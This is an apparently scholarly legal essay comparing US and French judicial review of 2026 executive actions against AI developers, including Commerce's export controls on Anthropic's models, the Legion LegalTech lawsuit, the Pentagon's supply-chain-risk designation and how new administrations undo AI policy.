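In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items that the export rules already cover. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein infer from the bill that BIS did not already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and one house cannot decide what an existing statute means.

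The second theory, which concerns the text a model produces, is more promising. The export statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs might qualify. If a user abroad asked for working code to break into a power company's network, the answer might itself be controlled, since the regulations already cover some hacking tools. But that would justify controlling only such answers, not, for example, a contract the model had shortened. Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any category of output, and, as Mayer Brown notes, it did not identify the controlled items for which the models were supposedly necessary.

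An American in Ohio who also lost access on 12 June was not receiving an export under any legal theory. Anthropic cut off its American users because it could not separate them from the rest.

The exclusion for published software would have given Anthropic a weaker defence, though the Harvard Law Review calls it plausible. The exclusion covers software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Millions of people could use Fable, but Anthropic never gave them a copy. That users see only answers is the most helpful fact for Anthropic on "release", but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic had published the model.

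### Copying a model through its answers

Commerce's best argument is that access can amount to transfer because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. With enough answers, the rival gains much of the capability without seeing the weights. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, have done this to its models. On this view, the answers are a written exchange that gradually reveals the technology, and the law should not depend on whether a competitor steals the weights or reconstructs the capability from the answers.

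Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and that the government feared the group would distil the model. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with the company.

The Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run object code, a version people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a determined engineer can work back from object code to source code. If that possibility does not make handing over a program a release of its source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make each answer a release of the model.

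Another difficulty is that distillation produces a different model. The copy may perform similarly on many tasks, but the copier has learned what the original does, not how its developer built it, whereas the regulations concern revealing technology. Commerce could answer that this distinction is too fine for a national security statute, since the capability is what matters to an adversary. A court might be somewhat sympathetic, particularly if the government produced evidence of a large copying campaign.

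Even then, the argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Distillation takes many queries, often sent through networks of false accounts, so a lawyer using the model on one contract is not copying it. Commerce would have had a far better claim to be controlling the transfer of a model if it had required a licence for customers above some query volume, or told Anthropic to shut down suspicious accounts.

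Commerce did not mention distillation in the letter. Anthropic said the trigger was a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

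On that version of events, the danger came from what a user might get Fable to write, so the argument again depends on the theory about outputs. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban could keep dangerous answers from foreigners. Rozenshtein treats this as a factual dispute between the two sides and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". The framework does seem plausible for weights and the most dangerous outputs. For a ban on all foreign use, the government's reading of "export" is the weaker one, and a court that required clear authorization from Congress would not find it.

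Hoefer also makes a practical argument for acting before the danger is certain, because a government can withdraw a licence but cannot take back a capability that has already spread. This is a good reason for Congress to give somebody the power to act early, but it does not change what the regulations mean by "release".

Commerce could also have published a rule. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". A year later, the list had no entry that covered Fable. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use its holding category for new technologies to publish a technical threshold that applies to every developer.

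### How the controls ended

Anthropic opposed the order without going to court. It called the order disproportionate and said the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It also sent technical staff to meet Commerce officials on 15 June. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, an article in Cyber Security News, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to relent. They agreed with Anthropic that the government had overstated the threat.

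On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying he had found enough safeguards to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not cover Fable, the model the general public used. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also recorded in the letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for its models.

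The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic had promised to report misuse, search its own systems for weaknesses and work with officials on later launches, and Commerce's AI testing centre had tested the company's new safety filter.

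Commerce probably could not have directly ordered what Anthropic promised. The export statute lets it require a licence, but section 4817 does not mention a duty to coordinate a product's domestic launch. A company that cannot sell its best model has a strong reason to make such promises, though, and it would be hard for anyone else to challenge them because Anthropic made them voluntarily.

The letter also changed what other developers could expect. At the July hearing, Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward under the voluntary scheme in Order 14409. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward. His answer linked the scheme, which has no penalties of its own, to an export power that no court has tested on an AI model.

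### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

On 23 June, a customer of Anthropic, rather than Anthropic itself, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because rivals would gain ground that it could not win back, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

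According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Legion asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block it temporarily while the case continued.

Legion's position as a plaintiff was reasonably strong because the order directly covered the Canadian developers. The government could say that Anthropic, not Commerce, had cut off Legion's American staff, but that argument did not extend to the Canadians.

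Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and no court is known to have ruled on whether his letter was lawful. A court cannot suspend a withdrawn order, and companies generally cannot recover lost business from the federal government in this kind of case. Legion could argue that the dispute was not over because Commerce might send a similar letter at any time, and Kessler's remarks in July would support that argument. Courts sometimes keep hearing a case for that reason, since otherwise an agency could escape review by withdrawing each order shortly before judgment. But the case would then concern a hypothetical future letter, and judges are reluctant to rule on hypotheticals.

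### How the export statute limits the courts

If Commerce had sent the same letter without citing any statute, a court could have reviewed it under the APA and would very probably have set it aside. But Commerce acted under the export statute. Under section 4821(a), as codified, the functions that officials exercise under the export control provisions "shall not be subject to" the APA's sections on rule-making, agency hearings and judicial review. So Anthropic and Legion could not rely on the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or failed to explain itself.

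According to the National Academies, Congress put a similar exclusion in the 1979 export statute, the only major export control law of its time to have one. The reasoning is that decisions about what to keep from foreign adversaries rest on secret information and must be quick. The exclusion did little harm while Commerce mostly dealt with shipments of machine tools to the Soviet bloc, but it matters more when the department can take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, including Americans.

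Two exceptions in section 4821 preserve hearing rights for companies that face civil penalties. Anthropic could therefore have ignored the letter, waited for a fine and argued at the hearing that answering prompts is not exporting. Few companies would choose that route, because a wilful breach is a crime and the people responsible can face up to twenty years in prison.

The remaining option is to claim that officials acted unconstitutionally or beyond their legal powers (*ultra vires*). Judges can hear such claims without the APA, but *ultra vires* claims are hard to win. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that they generally require an agency to have acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. A debatable reading of "release" would probably not meet that test, even if a judge thought it wrong.

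Legion may have had a better argument under section 4817(b)(4), which has received less notice. It bars Commerce from controlling technology that the president cannot regulate under IEEPA, including informational materials. The Harvard Law Review treats this limit as one that IEEPA has and the export regulations lack. That is true of the regulations, but Lutnick also invoked section 4817, which contains the limit. If Fable's answers are informational materials, Commerce violated an express ban rather than merely stretching a definition. Legion raised the informational materials argument in its complaint. The government could reply that IEEPA's protection has exceptions for items under certain export controls, and that the regulation on military intelligence was enough to support the letter anyway.

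The government would also argue that Congress knowingly gave it this power. A deliberate grant of power is the strongest support a statute can give the executive, and the export statute both makes that grant and keeps most challenges out of court. A French government would find the protection from challenges harder to obtain. In *Dame Lamotte* (1950), the Council of State considered a statute that barred appeals against certain decisions on farmland. It held that the action for excess of power is available against every administrative act, even without a provision for it, and that the statute had not excluded it. If a French minister had sent a letter like Lutnick's, the company could have challenged it in an administrative court in the normal way, whatever statute the minister had cited.

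## How US courts set aside executive action on AI

An opponent of a French decree can ask the Council of State to annul the decree itself, but nobody can do that with a US executive order. American plaintiffs instead sue the agencies and officials who carry out the order, and courts decide the cases on what those agencies did. This matters little to a company that an agency has already penalised, but a great deal to anyone who wants a ruling on whether the president could issue the order.

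### Why the president is hard to sue

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets courts set aside the actions of an "agency". Congress defined the word broadly, excluding itself and the courts, but did not mention the president. The Supreme Court addressed the omission in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). For the 1990 census, the Commerce Department had counted federal employees stationed abroad, most of them in the armed forces, as residents of their home states. This moved one House seat from Massachusetts to Washington State, and Massachusetts sued.

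The commerce secretary only reports the census figures to the president, who then tells Congress how many seats each state gets. The Court held that the secretary's report was not a final decision and that the president, who did make the final decision, was not an agency. Out of respect for the separation of powers, it would not apply the APA to the president unless Congress said so expressly. It still considered whether the president had violated the Constitution, and found that he had not.

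A president can use *Franklin* to shield a decision from APA review. Suppose a statute allowed the president to restrict dangerous AI models after a report from the commerce secretary. If the statute let the secretary sign the restriction, a developer could challenge it under the APA as arbitrary. If the president had to sign it, the developer could not challenge either the restriction or the report under the APA.

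The Court also limited constitutional claims in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). Senator Arlen Specter and others wanted to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, which President George H. W. Bush had approved under a 1990 statute on military bases. They argued that officials had not followed the statute's procedures, so Bush had no power to approve the closure and had violated the separation of powers. The Court held that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a statute, reasoning that otherwise every argument about a statute's wording would become a constitutional case. It also held that courts cannot review a choice that Congress left to the president's discretion.

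The steel companies could make a constitutional claim in 1952 because Truman's lawyers did not rely on any statute. Oddly, a president who names no statute is easier to attack on constitutional grounds than one who names a statute and exceeds it. That difference may be growing. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, courts read *Dalton* narrowly for three decades, until three panels of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, read it more broadly within a two-month period. Those panels refused to hear separation-of-powers claims from plaintiffs who could have argued that the executive had exceeded a statute.

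Presidents are still bound by statutes after *Dalton*, because plaintiffs can ask a court to stop officials from exceeding their statutory authority. In 1996, employers defeated Bill Clinton's order on striker replacement by suing his labour secretary. When the APA does not apply, though, such a suit is an *ultra vires* claim, which is hard to win.

### Standing, final action and remedies

A plaintiff in a federal court must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A developer that an agency orders to withdraw a model clearly has standing. An association normally needs a member who has standing, or damage to its own activities. The Supreme Court made it harder to rely on such damage in 2024, when it ruled that medical groups opposed to an abortion drug lacked standing. La Quadrature du Net could sue in France over the Paris police drones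 because it campaigns for privacy. In an American court it would probably have needed a member whom the drones had filmed or were about to film.

Under the APA, the plaintiff must also identify a final agency action. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final when the agency has finished making its decision and the action has legal consequences. Drafts and recommendations usually fail the first condition, and nonbinding requests fail the second.

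A plaintiff who wins under the APA normally gets vacatur, which means the court sets the agency's action aside for everyone, including people who never sued. But a court may send the matter back to the agency and leave the action in force meanwhile, depending on how serious the error is and how much disruption vacatur would cause. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, once left an action in force because vacatur threatened regional blackouts. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, because the Defense Department had put it on a list of Chinese military companies without proper notice, but the court left Hesai on the list.

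Vacatur works only against agencies. To stop officials from applying an unconstitutional presidential order, a plaintiff needs an injunction, and *Trump v. CASA* (2025) limited the reach of injunctions. Trump had ordered agencies to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States, and several district judges had blocked the order nationwide. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that these universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the federal courts. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but may not extend the protection to everyone else. The Court did not decide whether Trump's order was lawful or whether the APA allows vacatur.

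If a president ordered every frontier developer to obtain a licence and one developer won an injunction, officials could go on enforcing the order against the others, who would have to sue or join a class action. This burden is tolerable in an industry with perhaps a dozen rich companies at the frontier, but it would be much worse for the thousands of small firms that build products on the models.

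### Anthropic and the Pentagon, February and March 2026

The most important test so far of executive action against an AI company involved no executive order and began with two social media posts. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the facts in detail.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but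 kept those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

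At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though departments that depended on it would have six months. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies had begun cutting off access to Claude by the end of the day.

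Emil Michael, an under secretary who had led the contract negotiations, then signed a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had invoked two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive military systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies across the government similar powers and requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March.

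### What the San Francisco court decided

Lin blocked all three measures on 26 March while the case continued. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restrains the defendant agencies and the people who act for them, but not Trump, whom Anthropic had not sued. On 27 August Lin gave final judgment on the claims, and Anthropic won nearly all of them.

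The easiest claim concerned Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. It argued that his post was not a final agency action, because he could not have meant to give an order so far beyond his powers. Lin replied that review for lack of authority would be pointless if courts refused to review an act because the official had no authority for it. The ban took effect immediately, came from the head of the department and had already led law firms to warn their clients. In March, the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against the ban when she asked.

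Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, plant unwanted functions in it or otherwise subvert it. Michael had justified the designation by reasoning that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to a veto over military operations and therefore met this definition. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, such as malicious code, and not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term.

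The facts also went against the government. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but the government produced no evidence that Anthropic could access a model after delivery, and it stopped relying on that theory. Its remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. But Hegseth's department tests each version before using it, and its lawyers accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the department's lack of trust in Anthropic, which it attributed to the company's criticism in the press.

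Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to explain to Congress which milder measures the department had considered, but his letters to the committees mentioned none. The department's rules required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. Lin found that the designation was contrary to law and arbitrary, and that the reasons given for it appeared to be a pretext.

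Two constitutional claims succeeded against every agency that had taken part. For the free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without that criticism. Trump and Hegseth had made the first part easy to show by attacking the company's ideology and "arrogance" in the posts themselves. The government argued that the dispute was about a contract, but Anthropic had applied the same restrictions for two years without trouble, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when Lin asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

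Lin held that due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and let it reply before damaging its reputation and shutting it out of federal work. The government cited national security but showed no urgency. A reply might well have made a difference, since Anthropic could have explained that it cannot switch off a model on the department's systems.

A fifth claim concerned the agencies that had obeyed Trump's post. Under section 558 of the APA, an agency may not impose a sanction or issue an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". Lin found that nine agencies had violated it: the Defense Department, the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security, Energy, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The finding did not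 cover five others, including Commerce and NASA, because the record did not show that their actions were final.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government in the other case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over some lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin left the department free to do, but it does not explain why Anthropic's other customers had to choose between the company and the military.

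### The claim that failed

Anthropic also argued that Trump had acted *ultra vires* when he told every agency to stop using the company's products, because neither the Constitution nor a statute gave him that power. Lin ruled for the government on this claim against all the defendants.

The claim can be read in two ways, and it failed on both. If Anthropic meant that Trump had broken the federal purchasing statutes, its argument was statutory, and Lin cited *Dalton* for the rule that such an argument is not a constitutional claim. Anthropic had not sued under any purchasing statute and had only listed four in passing as examples. If Anthropic meant that Trump had no power at all, it had to show that he had clearly exceeded whatever authority the Constitution gives a president over the executive branch. Its few references to the statutes and to Congress's control of spending did not show this.

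The second version was difficult to argue because Truman had taken over private steel mills, whereas Trump was telling his own subordinates which software to use. A fuller argument might have done better, since Congress has legislated heavily on federal purchasing, and Trump's ban had no end date and covered agencies with no role in defence. But presidents direct their agencies every day, and a court would be reluctant to require a specific statute each time.

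Losing this claim did Anthropic little harm, because its free speech, due process and section 558 claims let it challenge the same instruction through the agencies that carried it out. Another company might not have such strong alternatives. If Trump had quietly told agencies to stop buying Claude and given a bland reason, Anthropic would have had far less evidence of retaliation. The case is therefore a strong precedent against punishing an AI company for its opinions, but a weak one on which actions a president needs a statute for.

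Lin decided that Anthropic should get both vacatur and a permanent injunction, and left the exact terms to a separate order. Vacatur alone would have removed Hegseth's measures but left Trump's instruction in place, so the agencies could have started following it again. The government objected that a court cannot give judgment against the president. Lin answered that Trump was not a party and that the relief was aimed at the agencies, as it had been in the steel case. *CASA* did not prevent this relief, because Anthropic wanted protection only for itself. The government does not have to buy anything from the company.

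### The second case, in Washington

The D.C. Circuit took a different view, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a war. The judges accepted, however, that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and they sped up the case.

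On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Department of War had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the opinion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority found no breach of the statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

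The two results differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" might do, while the 2018 act refers to "any person", so a government relying on the 2018 act does not have to portray an American company as an enemy. The judges also differed in how far they would defer to the military. Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed both judges in the majority, although George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented.

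Other suppliers are worried about the wider reading. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its petition that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required.

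The petition for rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts rehear very few cases, but a split panel and a conflicting ruling from California improve Anthropic's chances.

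The California case could also go further. The government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios expected the government to appeal against the August ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). In October Anthropic was still relying on that ruling, and its petition in Washington cited the conflict between the two courts as a reason for rehearing.

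Lin's ruling lifts the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the designation under the 2018 act has stayed in force throughout, so Claude remains shut out of the department's systems and of contractors' work on them. The department had cited two legal bases for excluding Claude and needed only one to be valid.

### Whether anyone could challenge the voluntary framework

The voluntary framework that agencies drew up under Executive Order 14409 is harder to challenge in court than a designation. The order gives nobody any rights against the government, and a plaintiff could not sue Trump under the APA. The plaintiff would have to sue the agencies that run the framework, such as the Commerce Department or the National Security Agency (NSA).

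The plaintiff would then have to identify a final agency action. The NSA completes its decision-making when it designates a covered frontier model, but the order attaches no penalty to the designation, so it fails the second condition in *Bennett*, that the action have legal consequences. A request to test a model for thirty days before early release also fails that condition if the developer can refuse.

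However, American courts do look past the label. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit held that guidance is reviewable if the agency treats it as binding in practice. Lin took a similarly practical view of Hegseth's post. For example, if the Energy Department refused to buy any model whose developer had declined the tests, a developer that lost a contract would have an injury and something definite to challenge. It could argue that the agency had made a binding rule without the public notice and comment that the APA normally requires. The government would answer that the APA exempts contracts and military matters from that procedure, and would have a fair chance of winning on that point.

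Few others would have standing. A developer that took part voluntarily would struggle to show that the government had injured it. A security company that wanted early access but didn't get it would have to show that officials, not the developer, had excluded it. A customer waiting for a delayed model would likewise have to show that officials had caused the delay. Legion LegalTech largely avoided this difficulty because Commerce had issued a formal order. An association that simply objected to secret testing would probably have its case dismissed at the first hearing.

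The best claim might not need a final agency action. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce a private company in order to suppress speech they dislike. If an official had told OpenAI that Commerce would send it an export letter unless it postponed GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have sued, arguing that the government was using a threat to suppress speech. It would have needed proof of the threat. Jeffrey Kessler's remark at a hearing that Commerce had "tools" for developers that did not come forward would help, but a general comment is much weaker evidence than a direct warning. The court would also have to accept that releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled.

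The first lawsuit about the scheme seeks only information. In September 2026, a nonprofit ethics watchdog sued the administration in federal court in Washington for failing to hand over material on the "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Such suits normally rest on the Freedom of Information Act, which works well for associations because anyone can request documents and a refusal is enough of an injury to sue.

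The government can withhold classified material, confidential business information and internal deliberations. The cyber benchmark is classified, and developers will say that their test results are trade secrets. The general terms of the framework are harder to withhold, since agencies have to publish their general policies and usually cannot use an unpublished policy against someone who did not know about it. Even a complete win would produce documents but would not stop any tests. The documents might show, however, whether officials had treated participation as optional, and any later challenge would depend on that fact.

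### The French and American actions compared

In France, an applicant challenges the decree itself, whether the president or the prime minister signed it. An American plaintiff has to wait until an agency has acted on the order, or is about to, and then sue that agency. Many more people can bring a challenge in France, especially associations.

On paper, the Council of State and a court applying the APA review similar things, namely the authority's powers, its procedure and the content of its decision. They differ when the head of the executive acts without a statute. A French court annuls the decree for lack of power, even if the applicant did not raise the point. An American court treats the lack of power as a constitutional question on which the plaintiff bears the burden, and Anthropic lost that claim partly because it argued the claim too briefly.

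Plaintiffs usually have six years to bring a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, the period runs from the day the agency's action injures the plaintiff, so a start-up founded in 2035 could challenge an agency rule from 2027, including over a skipped consultation. Congress can set shorter limits, and the 2018 supply chain act gives a company sixty days. In France, applicants have two months to challenge a decree directly. After that, they can still argue that the issuer lacked the power to make it, but not that a consultation was skipped.

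Vacatur cancels an agency's action much as annulment cancels a decree. US courts cannot vacate an executive order, which stays on the books even when a court has forbidden every defendant to apply it. Since *CASA*, such an injunction generally protects only the people who sued. American courts can be quicker, though. Anthropic had an injunction seventeen days after it filed and a ruling on its claims in under six months, about half the time an ordinary challenge to a decree takes in France. But the Council of State's judgment on a decree is final within the French courts, while Anthropic, nine months after it sued, has one ruling in its favor and one against.

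## What a new government can undo

How much of a predecessor's AI policy a new president or prime minister can end on the first day depends on what the legislature has enacted. For a scheme of testing frontier models before release, the positions are:

- If no statute mentions the tests, as with the voluntary framework under Order 14409, a signature is enough. A French prime minister can repeal an autonomous decree by issuing another decree.
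- If a statute merely permits the tests, a new president can still stop them the same day, but the power stays in the statute, so a later president could restart them without asking Congress again. A French prime minister has the same freedom, unless the statute cannot work without a decree.
- If a statute requires the tests, neither leader can cancel them alone. On the first day they can halt any rules that officials have not finished, start replacing the people in charge and ask the legislature to repeal the statute.

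A president can also decline to enforce a statute, as Trump did with the ban on TikTok. In 2024 Congress banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days, and later extended the pause several times. US courts have presumed since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Apple and Google still kept the app out of their American stores until mid-February, because a later Attorney General could have sought penalties from them.

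### The fate of Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He did so through Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revoked 67 Biden orders and 11 memoranda. Trump gave no reason specific to AI, and the law did not require one.

The revocation ended Biden's instructions to the agencies but did not by itself cancel what they had already done. Trump therefore told two of his policy advisers to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he set up a separate review for AI. As far as existing law allowed, agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind measures that stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI, or propose doing so. If a change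 could not take effect at once, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

The reporting duty for developers of the most capable models did not outlast Order 14110, because the Commerce Department had never turned the duty into a regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) only proposed adding reports on models and large computing clusters to the rules for industrial surveys. A proposed rule binds nobody, so the department's new leaders could drop it just by stopping work on it. They could also have finished it. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal rested mainly on Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act, and the Act was still in force.

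Under Biden, the White House budget office issued two memoranda to agencies, one on how they use AI and one on how they buy it. These were instructions within the government, so the office could replace them without consulting the public. Trump gave it sixty days to revise them, and it published new versions in early April 2025. The new versions dropped much of Biden's language on fairness but still required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, list their uses of AI and apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. One reason for the continuity is that Congress had passed statutes in 2020 and 2022 requiring guidance of this kind and the lists, so Trump could change much of the content but could not leave agencies without guidance.

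Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and no statute protected its name or mission. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it CAISI, and it lost part of its purpose. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes the change as part of a shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security. But CAISI continued to test models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after public release. NIST had made those agreements with each company, so revoking an order did not end them.

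The national emergency over foreign cyberattacks outlasted Order 14110 because Barack Obama had declared it in a 2015 order that was not on the list of revoked orders. Biden had used Order 14110 to amend Obama's order. In March 2025, Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that Order 14110 had been revoked but the emergency remained in effect. Another Biden order, on building AI infrastructure, lasted six months longer than Order 14110. Trump replaced it in July 2025 with his own order on data centres, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records.

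The AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's January 2025 rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights, was a regulation in force. Because it relied on the Export Control Reform Act, not Order 14110, revoking the order did not affect it. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office.

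The formal repeal took much longer. Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Ten months after the press release, companies had an official promise of non-enforcement but no repeal, which, according to Pillsbury, left them to make risk-based decisions about compliance. A new administration could have decided to enforce the original rule.

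Commerce could have published a repeal without this delay, because export rules are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's procedures. But it had said it also wanted a more streamlined replacement, and officials had probably not decided what that should be.

### Why a final regulation takes longer to undo

To repeal most US regulations, an agency has to go through the APA's rule-making process. It must publish its plan, invite and consider comments, and publish a final rule with reasons, usually at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. This often takes a year or more, and companies remain bound in the meantime, although the agency can relax enforcement.

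If Commerce had finished its reporting rule in 2024, Trump's officials would have had to follow a similar process to undo it. The Defense Production Act's own procedure for regulations also gives the public at least thirty days to comment, except in urgent cases.

Rules adopted near the end of a presidency are easier to undo. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majority in both houses, with no filibuster in the Senate, if the president signs the resolution. The agency then cannot adopt a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a statute allowing it. An administration that issues an AI rule in its last months therefore risks preventing later administrations from adopting a similar one without new legislation.

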